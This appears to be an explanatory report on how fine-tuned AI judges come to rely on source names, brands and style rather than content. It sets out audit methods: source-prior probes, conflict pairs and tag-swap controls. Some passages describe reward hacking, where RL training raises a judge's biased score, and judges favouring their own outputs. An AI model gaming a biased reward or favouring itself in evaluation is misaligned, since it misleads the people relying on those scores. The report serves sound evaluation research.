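# How fine-tuned AI judges come to rely on names and brands, and how to test for it

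## Judges, name tags and shortcuts

In AI evaluation, a judge is a model that scores another system's output or picks the better of two outputs. This practice is usually called LLM-as-a-judge (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots). A judge that takes images or video as well as text is a vision-language judge. Developers turned to judges because human annotation is slow and expensive, and because many older automatic metrics count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which works badly on open-ended answers. In one example from *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023), the question is how many albums a band would have made if it had produced two more than its actual two. The correct answer, "4", gets zero on the word-overlap metrics, while a broken-off sentence that repeats the band's name scores higher. The paper's judge gives the correct answer 10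 and the fragment 1.

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge's bias as a systematic, non-random tendency that can pull its verdicts away from an objective standard. It lists length, position in the prompt, gender and preference for the judge's own output among the common types. Reliance on names is another, and fine-tuning can create it. Suppose a company trains a judge on several thousand past comparisons, each labelled with its winner, and one vendor's product won most of them. If the training examples show the vendor's name, the judge can match the labels well by reading the name and barely using the work being judged.

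### What judges do and where their verdicts go

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample prompts for the two common formats. In the pointwise scoring prompt, the judge reads one question and one response, reasons briefly, and returns a whole number from 1 to 10. In the pairwise comparison prompt, the judge reads two responses and names the better one. Either prompt can include a reference answer.

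The two formats shade into each other. JudgeLM scores both answers and then declares the higher score the winner. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, an open-source library for running judge benchmarks with interchangeable judges, also ask for two scores, from 0 to 10, and convert the gap into a probability that answer B wins:

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(s_B − s_A)))

Equal scores give 0.5 and a two-point lead gives about 0.65. A name can therefore change a judge's scores, and any average based on them, without changing any winner.

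Many teams prompt a large commercial model. Others fine-tune a smaller open model, meaning they train it further on labelled judgments. Zhu and colleagues trained models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on 100,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled. The smallest could judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight data-centre GPUs. They wanted to cut costs, keep user data private and have a judge that did not change when a vendor updated its model. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, give the same reasons three years later and add latency. *From Text to Voice* (2026) recommends open judges, though not necessarily tuned ones, to organisations that cannot send customer data to an outside service. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains one compact judge to do the work of a deliberating panel, which saves the cost of running several models.

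The case for tuning is weaker than it was in 2023, though. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small models with no judge-specific training, and the best of them, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, matched the answer key on 89.55% of verdicts across eight closed tasks. Phi-4 was given the reference answer for those tasks, and it dropped to ninth place on open-ended conversations. Lushtaku and colleagues compared one tuned judge, Skywork-Critic-70B, with prompted models, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tuned judge reached 0.08 against human preferences, while an untuned model of 31 billion parameters reached 0.17 at a third of the price. One tuned judge is weak evidence about all of them, but *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that tuned judges can do well in particular settings without being general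 substitutes for stronger evaluators. That may be enough for a team with one product and its own labels. But such a team may have labels from only a handful of sources, and then one name can easily account for most of the winning answers.

How much a judge's name preference matters depends on how its verdicts are used. On leaderboards such as AlpacaEval, a judge compares each candidate model with a fixed baseline on 805 instructions, and the win rate sets the ranking. A judge that favours a name ranks the models in the wrong order but does little other harm.

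A judge's bias spreads further when its verdicts serve as rewards. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its outputs earn higher scores, and a judge may supply those scores. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses judges as small as 3 billion parameters for this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, so training can raise the score by increasing the bias alone.

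*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) measured what passes from judge to trained model in 814 training runs. The models learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the model memorised it for that question, and little carried over to other questions. A judge's tendency to reject answers across a whole category did carry over. One judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model it trained then refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals to which it had previously known the answer. In a separate test, Yue and Vance set only those twelve verdicts by hand, and refusals rose from 5% with all twelve accepted to 90% with all twelve rejected.

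Yue and Vance found that models trained with graders that rewarded long answers also wrote long answers to new questions, in all eight runs. They did not test names, but a brand name is at least as easy to produce as a long answer, so a model trained under a name-biased judge would plausibly learn to write the name.

Peer review is a third use, and so far a more cautious one. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, a large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review. The system was a pipeline around a frontier model and didn't include a small tuned judge. It gave no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. Authors and reviewers were anonymous to each other, and the quality check on the AI reviews covered, among other things, text that revealed who the authors were.

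### How identity reaches a judge

A name tag is any mark that shows who made or owns the item being judged, such as the name of a model, an author or a brand.

The simplest case is a name tag outside the work being judged, such as a prompt line that reads "Response from" followed by a model's name, or a filename that includes the vendor. These tags are often accidental. For example, a script that builds prompts from a results folder can copy the folder names into them. An engineer can easily fix this by deleting the field. JudgeLM's sample prompt uses the neutral labels Answer 1 and Answer 2 for its candidates.

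Neutral labels don't remove names that appear inside the work itself. A chatbot may introduce itself in its reply, a report may have the firm's name in the footer, and a product photograph may show the logo. Removing these means editing the item, which can damage what the judge should assess. A model's phrasing and layout may also identify it even when no name appears. These style cues are not name tags, and they make it harder to work out what a judge has learned from its labels.

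### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the training labels but is not what the judge is meant to assess. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. The training pictures always have stars in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners, so either position or shape is enough to predict the label. The network learns position and ignores shape. It scores well on new pictures with the same arrangement but falls to random guessing when the positions no longer match.

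A close parallel to a name tag comes from medicine. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. A judge that relies on names does the same with a model's name and that model's win rate, its source prior. This can happen even when the labels are perfectly accurate. JudgeLM's training answers came from 11 models, and if one model in a pool like that really is better, accurate labels will make it win more often.

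Geirhos and colleagues' definition needs a second, different test set before anyone can apply it. A definition that works on the training data alone comes from Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, who studied ordinary text classifiers rather than judges. They use conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about a label y once a token t (a word or piece of a word) is known to be present:

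H(y | t) = −Σ p(y | t) log₂ p(y | t)

The entropy of the label given a token is 1 bit if the two labels are equally likely and the token is uninformative, and 0 if the token always comes with the same label. They call a set of tokens spurious when the entropy given any token in the set is far below the entropy given any token outside it, but they set no numerical cutoff for "far below". In their clean data sets, most tokens barely reduce uncertainty about the label, so a token that determines the label stands out.

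In pairwise judging, the feature to test is which answer carries the name, rather than just whether the name appears. If a brand appears in every comparison, half the time in answer A and half in answer B, knowing that it is present leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about which answer won, even if the brand nearly always wins.

Low entropy makes a feature suspect but doesn't prove it is a shortcut. The word "masterpiece" would probably have low entropy in film reviews too, and a film-review classifier ought to use it. Mateos Salles and colleagues concede that some links between token and label are meaningful, so someone still has to decide what the judge is supposed to assess.

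### What LoRA changes in the model

Small judges are often tuned versions of open models, and a common way to tune one cheaply is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). A language model consists largely of weight matrices, big tables of numbers that multiply its internal signals. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry. LoRA leaves the original matrix W₀ as it is and adds a correction:

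W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Training changes only A and B and leaves W₀ frozen. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is much smaller than d or k. The rank is the number of independent directions the correction can use, and α is a constant that scales the correction. At rank 16, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

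B starts at zero, so at the first step the tuned judge and the original model are identical. Any later difference comes from the correction BA, and subtracting it restores the original exactly, so an auditor can always compare the tuned judge with the untuned one. Even a small correction can hold a shortcut, because "favour the side with this name" is a very simple rule to store. How the choice of rank affects this has to be tested by experiment, and the results are less clear-cut than one might expect.

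### Why accuracy on similar data hides the problem

Suppose a judge is trained on 1,000 pairs in which either candidate is equally likely to win. The name points to the winner in 90% of the pairs, and the content, meaning any evidence of quality the judge can extract from the work itself, does so in 75%. Given the winner, the two clues are independent.

| Name points to | Content points to | Pairs |
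|---|---|---|
| winner | winner | 675 |
| winner | loser | 225 |
| loser | winner | 75 |
| loser | loser | 25 |

The best way to combine independent clues is to add their log-odds. The name contributes ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 and the content ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. When they agree, the total is 3.30, or 96% confidence. When they conflict, the name leads by 1.10, or 75% confidence. This matches the table, where the name is right in 225 of the 300 conflicting pairs. So the best predictor on these data always follows the name. The name alone leaves 0.47 bits of entropy about the winner, compared with 0.81 for the content alone.

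The name-following judge scores 90% on held-out pairs from the same source. A judge that used only the content would score 75%, so a team that picks its model by held-out accuracy would reject the content-only judge. When the names are assigned at random, the name-following judge falls to chance (50%), while the content-only judge still scores 75%.

Content moves the first judge's confidence between 75% and 96% but never changes its verdict. Anyone who checked only whether the judge responds to quality would find that it does. In real data, content is a stronger clue in some pairs than in others. It can outweigh the name when the difference in quality is large, but the name then decides the close pairs, where a judge is most useful. The arithmetic shows which predictor fits the training data best, but it doesn't prove that a real network will learn it.

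Assigning names at random is an established method in labour economics. Employers see things about applicants that researchers do not, so a gap in hiring rates could always reflect some unrecorded difference between applicants. To avoid this problem, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They gave the résumés White-sounding or African-American-sounding names at random, a design they took from British studies going back to 1970. Résumés with White-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with African-American-sounding names about one for every 15. They also varied the quality of the résumés and found that a White-sounding name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience.

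The tag swap applies the same idea to judges by exchanging two candidates' name tags and changing nothing else. It also has the same difficulty, because a name can suggest more than one thing. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to ask whether employers were reacting to race or to the social class a name suggests, so they checked the names against mothers' education in birth records and found little relationship. A brand name likewise has several associations, such as a reputation and a price range. A swap can show that the names changed the verdict, but it may not show which association was responsible.

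## Checking whether names alone predict the training labels

An auditor needs a working judge to run a tag swap, but can check the labels for problems earlier by measuring how many winners someone could guess from knowing only who made the two candidates.

### Counting wins and fitting a probe

The count to start with is the source prior of each source g, which may be a model, a vendor or an author:

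π(g) = comparisons g won / comparisons g appeared in

A vendor that won 300 of its 400 comparisons has a prior of 0.75. For a new pair, the auditor predicts that the candidate whose source has the higher prior will win. The counts have to come from training data only, because otherwise each pair's own label helps to predict itself, which matters most for sources that appear only a few times. The usual method is to divide the pairs into five parts, called folds, and predict each fold from the win rates in the other four.

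A content-blind probe predicts the training label from the two sources and the two lengths, without the work itself. It is normally a logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. A source may win often because its answers are long, so fitting the probe with and without length helps separate the effect of the source from the effect of length. Before LLM judges existed, researchers used the same idea in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They exposed flawed datasets by training classifiers on only the second sentence.

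Some ways of building a dataset almost guarantee that such a probe will work. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied pairs for direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot directly on chosen and rejected answers, without a judge. One cheap way to make such pairs is to have a large and a small model answer every prompt and to label the large model's answer as the winner. Let p_c be the share of the large model's answers that have some surface feature, such as bullet points, and p_r the share of the small model's. If the two models write independently, a classifier that sees only this feature picks the winner with accuracy

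1/2 + 1/2 |p_c − p_r|

If a feature appears in 80% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's, guessing the label from that feature is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap comes from how the models differ. A visible name is the extreme case. It appears in 100% of one model's answers and none of the other's, so the name alone predicts every label.

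Averaging across tasks can also hide the gap. Suppose the large model uses more bullet points than the small one in maths and fewer in coding. Bullet points could then predict the labels no better than chance overall, but with 75% accuracy within each subject, so an auditor should fit the probe separately for each kind of task. Curci and colleagues show that drawing answers from a larger pool of models weakens the effect, since each model then wins some comparisons and loses others. A larger pool doesn't remove the effect if the better models share a habit, such as writing long answers.

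### The EmoPrefer audit

*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ran these checks on EmoPrefer, a dataset of videos that each come with two written descriptions of a person's emotional state. A judge has to predict which description a human annotator preferred. The first version, from *EmoPrefer* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2025), contains only the 574 pairs on which three annotators agreed. The second version has 2,096 pairs, each labeled by one annotator, with descriptions written by seven systems, or generators. *MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) offered both versions as training data for a public competition. Yang and colleagues used the second version and dropped its 471 ties, which left 1,625 pairs.

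The two main judges were tuned with LoRA at rank 16. The text judge, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, received only the two descriptions. The audio-visual judge, built on Qwen2.5-Omni at the same size, also received video frames and sound. Neither was given information about which system wrote which description. Both were trained on every pair in both orders, because a judge trained on only one order had scored 79.7 with the candidates in one order and 30.9 with them reversed.

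The scores are weighted F1, the competition's measure. F1 combines precision and recall for each of the two possible answers, and the weighted version averages the two results by how often each answer is correct. The score can be read much like percentage accuracy, with guessing near 50.

| Predictor | All pairs (1,625) | Similar length (310) | Label contradicts prior (552) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
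| Generator only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and generator | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Source prior alone | 64.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Tuned text judge | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Tuned audio-visual judge, 12 frames | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Tuned audio-visual judge, reasons first | 59.7 | 58.9 | 41.5 |

The probe with 18 inputs scored 65.8, and the two main judges scored 66.5 and 66.8. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 63.2 to 68.2 for the probe and from 64.4 to 69.1 for the audio-visual judge. A judge could still be a point or two better than the probe without the difference showing in these data. However, Yang and colleagues chose each main judge's best checkpoint by its score on the held-out fold, which inflates the judges' scores. Any true advantage over the probe is probably small.

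The video made no detectable difference. Among the 310 pairs whose descriptions differ in length by less than 15%, only the text judge was right on 38 and only the audio-visual judge was right on 37. Raising the number of frames from 12 to 16, or using 8 frames without sound, changed the score by no more than half a point. This is the most surprising result in the audit, because tone of voice and facial expression should matter in an emotion benchmark. However, it applies only to these judges, and a stronger model might get more from the video.

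### How the judges could know the source

The probe uses the true source from the dataset's records, while the judges have to infer it, which turns out to be easy. Yang and colleagues trained a simple word-frequency classifier to identify the system that produced each description. It was right 99.5% of the time on held-out pairs, while guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model can surely pick up the same cues, although the classifier's accuracy doesn't prove that the judges use them. The cues are useful in every comparison because the two descriptions in a pair always come from different systems.

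Knowing the source helps predict the human label because the systems' win rates range from 32% to 79%. The source prior agrees with the human label on 1,073 of the 1,625 pairs, or 66%. Length explains only part of the differences in win rates, because the system with the longest descriptions wins 63% of its comparisons, well below the top rate.

Two further tests confirmed that the probe depends on source. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the source records and refitted the generator-only probe, its score fell from 65.5 to 47.3. When they kept the combined probe unchanged and swapped the two candidates' sources at test time, 45% of its decisions flipped. Swapping the lengths flipped 32%, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance according to McNemar's test, which compares two sets of outcomes on the same pairs. These tests examine the probe, and the same swap isn't possible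 for a judge that infers source from style, because the style is part of the text.

### Pairs where the label and the prior conflict

An equal score doesn't prove that a judge is following the source, because it could also reach 66 by comparing each description with the video and choosing correctly about two times in three. To distinguish these explanations, Yang and colleagues looked at the 552 pairs where the human preferred the description from the source with the lower prior. If quality is as easy to see in these pairs as in the rest, a judge that used only content should score about as well on both.

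The tuned judges did far worse. The text judge followed the prior on 79.7% of the conflict pairs, and the 12-frame audio-visual judge did so on 73.0%. Yang and colleagues report a range of 63–80% for trained judges, but the individual rates they list for judges trained to pick a winner directly run from 69.0% to 79.7%. A judge trained to write a short rationale before its verdict followed the prior on 59.4%. It was also the least accurate overall, so asking for reasons mostly made its verdicts less consistent.

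In a rough calculation that treats the text judge's F1 as accuracy, the judge agreed with the prior on about 90% of the pairs where the prior was right and 80% of those where the prior was wrong. The judge therefore used some information that the prior lacked, but not much.

Labelling errors complicate this result. If the better source wrote the better description but the annotator picked the other one by mistake, the pair counts as a conflict, and a judge that correctly prefers the better description counts as following the prior. Lian and colleagues found that annotators of the first version agreed with one another on 69.3% of non-tied pairs, about the rate expected if each annotator independently erred 19% of the time. If the second version's labels are equally noisy, the prior picks the truly better description about 76% of the time, and a perfect judge would side with the prior on 42%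 of the conflict pairs, much less often than the tuned judges do.

With an error rate of 30%, however, the same arithmetic gives 79%, almost exactly the text judge's figure. A perfect judge would then match only 70% of the labels overall, close to the tuned judges' results. Labels that bad would be noisier than the first version's, and a 7-billion-parameter judge is unlikely to be perfect. But each pair had only one annotator, so there is no direct way to measure the error rate. Having three people relabel the 552 conflict pairs would be more informative than training another judge on them.

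### What remained after removing length and source

Yang and colleagues then tried to train a judge that could not use length or source. They adapted ODIN, an earlier method for separating length from quality in reward models, which are judges that give each answer a score for use in training. Their version scores each description separately for content, length and source, then adds the three scores.

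The main part of the training loss falls when the preferred description gets the higher total score. A second part penalises correlation between the content score and either description length or the source prior, and trains the other two scores to track length and the source prior instead. A third part penalises overlap between the weights behind the three scores. At test time, the judge picks the winner using only the content score, which comes from the "content head".

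In the text version, the decorrelation penalty had its intended effect. The content score's correlation with length and with the prior fell below 0.1, and the judge agreed with the prior on 48% of conflict pairs. But its overall score was 50.5, which is chance, while the same model trained without the penalty scored 61.3. With video and sound, the content head scored 46.2, compared with 58.2 for a simpler control without decorrelation. The content head reached 58.4 on the conflict pairs, but only because it tended to choose against the prior, which raises the score on those pairs and lowers it on the others.

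The judges may have fallen to chance because they had learned almost nothing except length and source, or because the penalty also removed information about real quality. If one system does describe emotions better, any accurate quality score will correlate with that system's win rate, and the loss penalizes the score for that correlation. The content head can then use only whether a description is better or worse than usual for its source. This may be too hard to learn from about 1,300 training pairs with one annotator each, even if the information is there. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that decorrelation can remove legitimate signals, so the result can't show that the descriptions contain no usable evidence of quality.

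### Judges that never saw the labels

Models lean towards certain sources even before tuning. Yang and colleagues ran three models on the same pairs without training them on EmoPrefer. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 64.3 overall and followed the prior on 64% of conflict pairs. Qwen2.5-VL, which takes video without sound, scored 64.9 and followed the prior on 67%. LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 55.7 and followed it on 56%. None of them could have learned the win rates in this experiment, so the most likely explanation is that they and the annotators favour the same kind of description.

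Tuning seems to have strengthened the leaning. The untuned Qwen2.5-Omni scored 36.5 on the conflict pairs and the tuned 12-frame version scored 27.5, while the overall score rose by only 2.5 points. This is the most useful comparison in the audit for a team deciding whether to tune, but it covers only one model and one dataset, and the dataset showed no names. If names were visible, the judge could rely on them without having to recognise a style.

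The untuned results also weaken a claim by the competition's organisers. Lian and colleagues reported a score of 78.7 for the untuned Qwen2.5-Omni on the competition's separate test set of 379 pairs, and took its lead over other models as a sign that human preferences track what is visible and audible in the videos. A model that shares the annotators' taste in writing could get a similar score without checking the video. Yang and colleagues didn't audit that test set, so they haven't shown that this happened there.

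A preference that judges share with people is not necessarily a fault. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges that score speech, shows why human data are needed to interpret a judge's preferences. Human listeners preferred a sad reading to a neutral reading of the same words only 22% of the time, so the judges' rate of 40% does not by itself show a bias against sad readings. Judges preferred happy readings to neutral ones 53% of the time, but listeners did so only 41% of the time, so the listeners did not share that preference.

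A judge can also inherit preferences from its base model, and its training data can shift them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. It also reports that reward models trained on the Tulu project's preference data favoured Tulu's answers more than those trained on another dataset did. An auditor who measures only the tuned judge can't tell which preferences it inherited and which it learned during fine-tuning.

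### The same check on other data

EmoPrefer's first version is even harder to interpret than its second. The first version has only two sources, so every pair compares the same two. On the 563 pairs left after removing ties, a length-only probe and a source-only probe each score 79.7. Only one pair has descriptions of similar length, so no subset of the data can separate the effect of length from that of source.

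The best tuned judges scored within a point of a regression given only the source of each description. *Learning to Prefer Reliably* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined three LoRA-tuned judges and reached 80.3 on the same 563 pairs, compared with 66.3 for the untuned GPT-5.5. A follow-up, *EmoGavel* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reached 79.75 with a single judge. The comparison with the regression is rough because these judges were trained on the second version of the dataset and the regression on the first.

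Both papers include a better test of content. The researchers planted one error in a copy of a preferred description, for example by reversing the emotion, exaggerating its intensity or deleting a piece of evidence. The original and the altered copy are almost identical in style, so recognising the source doesn't help. Ordinary tuning raised Qwen3-Omni's score on natural pairs from 73.4 to 75.7 but lowered its average on planted errors from 70.2 to 68.3. A judge learning to read the descriptions more carefully should have improved on both.

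Qwen2.5-Omni improved on both, and its planted-error average rose from 58.0 to 70.2. But about two-thirds of that gain came from the deletion pairs, where the altered copy is always shorter, so a preference for longer text is enough to pick the original. The EmoGavel judge, which also learned to locate and repair the errors, averaged 88.2 on planted errors. It clearly gained a skill that the probe lacks, but that skill barely shows in its score on natural pairs.

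Similar patterns appear in judges of generated video. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) predicted human preferences on three video benchmarks from the two generators' head-to-head record in the training folds. This rule was right on 77.4%, 74.1% and 78.2% of pairs, while VideoReward, a reward model trained on human preferences, was right on 73.2%, 69.9% and 50.6%. A few models beat the rule, and the best reached 80.8% on the second benchmark. On the third, none of the nine reward models came within ten points of the rule, but the rule had learned from that benchmark's own labels and the reward models had not.

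Li and colleagues also found signs that VideoReward's scores reflected a ranking of video generators carried over from its training data. On the third benchmark, people chose clips by the generator CogVideo in 28.1% of its comparisons. VideoReward's scores favored CogVideo in 40.9%, close to its 44.8% win rate in the data the paper uses to represent VideoReward's training set. VideoReward also overrated the other generator in its training data and underrated the two that were absent from it. Li and colleagues point out that, with four generators, such a pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

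The evidence for chatbots comes from human ratings, not tuned judges. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the model's identity and its reply's position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding every measured text feature raised this only to 25.6%. Some of the model effect must reflect real differences in quality, but training on ratings like these would still reward a judge for learning which model wrote what.

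Some datasets look cleaner. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences survived paraphrasing and concludes that the models were not relying on style. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the six subsets of RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict the labels. Length and formatting were the main predictors in one subset, while in another none of 95 candidate features predicted the labels reliably. That subset may be clean, or the search may have been unable to express the right feature. A probe that predicts the labels poorly is therefore only mildly reassuring, and results from one subset don't carry over to another.

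### Slices to hold out and when to stop

Yang and colleagues recommend using several annotators and reporting scores separately for conflict pairs and for each pairing of sources. They also recommend source-balanced pairs, which this report treats as a repair. They set no threshold for abandoning a dataset or a judge, so the thresholds below are judgement calls.

1. Compute each source's win rate and its head-to-head records on the training folds. Fit the probe with source only, length only and both, for each kind of task. Then shuffle the sources and refit, to see what the probe scores when source carries no information.

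2. Before tuning, hold out a random sample, a set of pairs with similar lengths, a set where the label contradicts the prior, and a set where both candidates come from the same source. EmoPrefer has no same-source pairs, so a team may have to collect them specially. With 100 pairs, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and with 550 about four.

3. Have at least three people relabel the conflict pairs, and keep those on which most of them still prefer the candidate with the lower prior.

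4. Run the untuned model on every slice, then tune a small pilot judge and run it on the same slices.

If the probe scores well above its shuffled version and there are too few conflict or same-source pairs to test on, the team should not start the full training run. EmoPrefer's first version shows why, because a judge could score 80 on it without anyone being able to say what the score meant.

The run should also stop if the pilot judge does no better than the probe on the random sample and gets fewer than half of the relabelled conflict pairs right. The first condition alone could mean that the labels are noisy or that the best source really is better. A judge that meets both conditions predicts no measurably better than the win rates alone, and on most conflict pairs it picks the usual winner even though several people agreed that the other candidate was better. If the untuned model did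 better on those pairs, the training labels are the likely cause, and training on more of them will probably make the judge worse.

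## Building paired controls for name tags

Win rates can show that a name was a good predictor of the winning answer in the training data, but a tag swap is needed to find out whether the tuned judge uses the name.

### Why comparing different authors isn't enough

Averaging the scores a judge gives to each vendor's ordinary output takes less work than building paired controls, but it mixes any effect of the name with differences in the quality of the vendors' products.

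*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Ten language models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7, with no indication of which model had made each one. The models wrote no text for the selections, so no judge could recognise its own phrasing.

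The model Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others'. This gap isn't necessarily favouritism, because nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores, and 0.18 points when they included them.

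The comparison also did not detect a real effect. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had scored about equally and described each one either as the judge's own or as another language model's. The same selections scored about 0.4 points higher when described as the judge's own.

Statistical adjustment worked in the first experiment because ten judges had scored every selection. A team with a single tuned judge has no such independent measure of quality, and that judge's scores may contain the bias.

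### The versions of each test item

A full set of controls shows the judge the same pair of texts in several versions.

| Version | What the judge sees | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Tags swapped | The same two texts with their names exchanged | Whether the name changes the verdict when the texts don't change |
| Tags removed | The two texts with no name line | Whether one name helps its text or the other name hurts |
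| Neutral tag | The same uninformative tag on both texts | Whether the verdict depends on having a name line at all |
| Placebo tags | Two invented names, then the same two exchanged | How often any exchange of names changes the verdict |
| Both orders | The texts change places and take their names with them | Whether the judge favours a position |
| Same text under both tags | One text twice, with a different name on each copy | Whether the name matters when there is no difference in content |
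| Unseen names | Real names absent from the fine-tuning data, then exchanged | Whether the judge favours the trained name or familiar names in general |

The tag swap is the central test, and the other versions help interpret it. Removing the tags changes two things at once, because the judge loses the names and also gets a prompt with a different layout. Results in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) suggest that the layout can matter more than the names. In that study, five small open models judged 1,000 pairs of summaries. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 of the pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older extraction software. The table shows how many times each judge picked summary 1 when asked for a direct verdict.

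| Judge | No labels | Original labels | Labels swapped | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Mistral picked summary 1 every time the summaries had labels, even when the labels were swapped or replaced with placebos. Its verdicts therefore depended on the presence of labels, not on which summary had which label. The first two columns alone would wrongly suggest that the label "LLM" had determined every verdict. Tapwal and colleagues describe the jump from the first column to the second as anchoring on the label, but the other two columns don't support that for this judge. They also say that they randomised the order of the summaries, so it is unclear why Mistral always picked summary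 1. Gemma did react to the names, but swapping them changed its result by only 20 percentage points, less than half of the 46-point jump from the unlabelled version.

A fine-tuned judge may be even more sensitive to a missing tag, because every prompt in its training data had one. The neutral tag avoids this problem by keeping the line and putting the same word, such as "Vendor", on both sides. The version without tags is still worth running because it shows how the judge will behave if the team strips names in production, and it gives a baseline for measuring whether a tag raises or lowers scores. Chae and colleagues used unlabelled scores this way and found that the self label raised scores while the other label lowered them.

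Putting the same text under both tags removes content from the comparison. The result is probably close to a worst case, since a name has the most influence when the texts don't differ. An auditor shouldn't report it as the judge's typical behaviour. The test also checks whether the judge can recognise a tie. Without labels, none of the five judges in the table called a tie in 1,000 near-equal pairs, even though the prompt allowed it.

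Placebo tags and unseen names are easy to confuse. A placebo is an invented name, so the judge can't have learned anything about it, but it can still sound expensive or foreign. Using several placebos and assigning them at random reduces the risk that such associations skew the results. An unseen name belongs to a real vendor that never appeared in the fine-tuning labels but that the base model may know from its original training. If the judge favors the vendor that won most of its training comparisons and ignores the names of other well-known vendors, the fine-tuning labels are the likely source of the preference. If it favors every well-known name, the preference may come from the base model.

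The wording of the tag matters too. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) put one short sentence about each response after the pair, with the same grammar and punctuation for every label. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of human and AI judges of literary style, compared unlabelled, correctly labelled and reverse-labelled versions, then repeated the AI test with other wordings to check that the effect didn't depend on one phrase. For a tuned judge, the main test should use the exact format of the training prompts, because the judge may have learned to look for the name where those prompts put it.

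A name swap also has to be complete, because if a chatbot names itself in its reply, changing only the tag leaves the item with two conflicting names. The auditor should search each text for the names under test and either replace every mention or drop the pair. For logos, the auditor needs to mask or edit the image instead.

Running the whole set takes little compute with a small judge. Testing both name assignments in both orders takes four prompts per pair. Doing this for the trained, placebo and unseen names takes 12, and the neutral and untagged versions in both orders add four. That makes 3,200 prompts for 200 pairs, not counting any same-text items.

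### Flip rate and net follow rate

Before running a tag swap, the auditor picks the name to test. A verdict moves with the name if the judge chooses whichever text carries it in both versions. A verdict moves against the name if the judge chooses the text without it both times. If the judge chooses the same text in both versions, the verdict stays. With b verdicts moving with the name and c against it, out of n pairs:

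flip rate = (b + c) / n

net follow rate = (b − c) / n

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the tags change, whether because of the tags or by chance. The net follow rate shows whether those changes favour the name on balance. If 20 of 200 verdicts change in favour of the name and 20 change against it, the net follow rate is zero, even though the flip rate is 20%.

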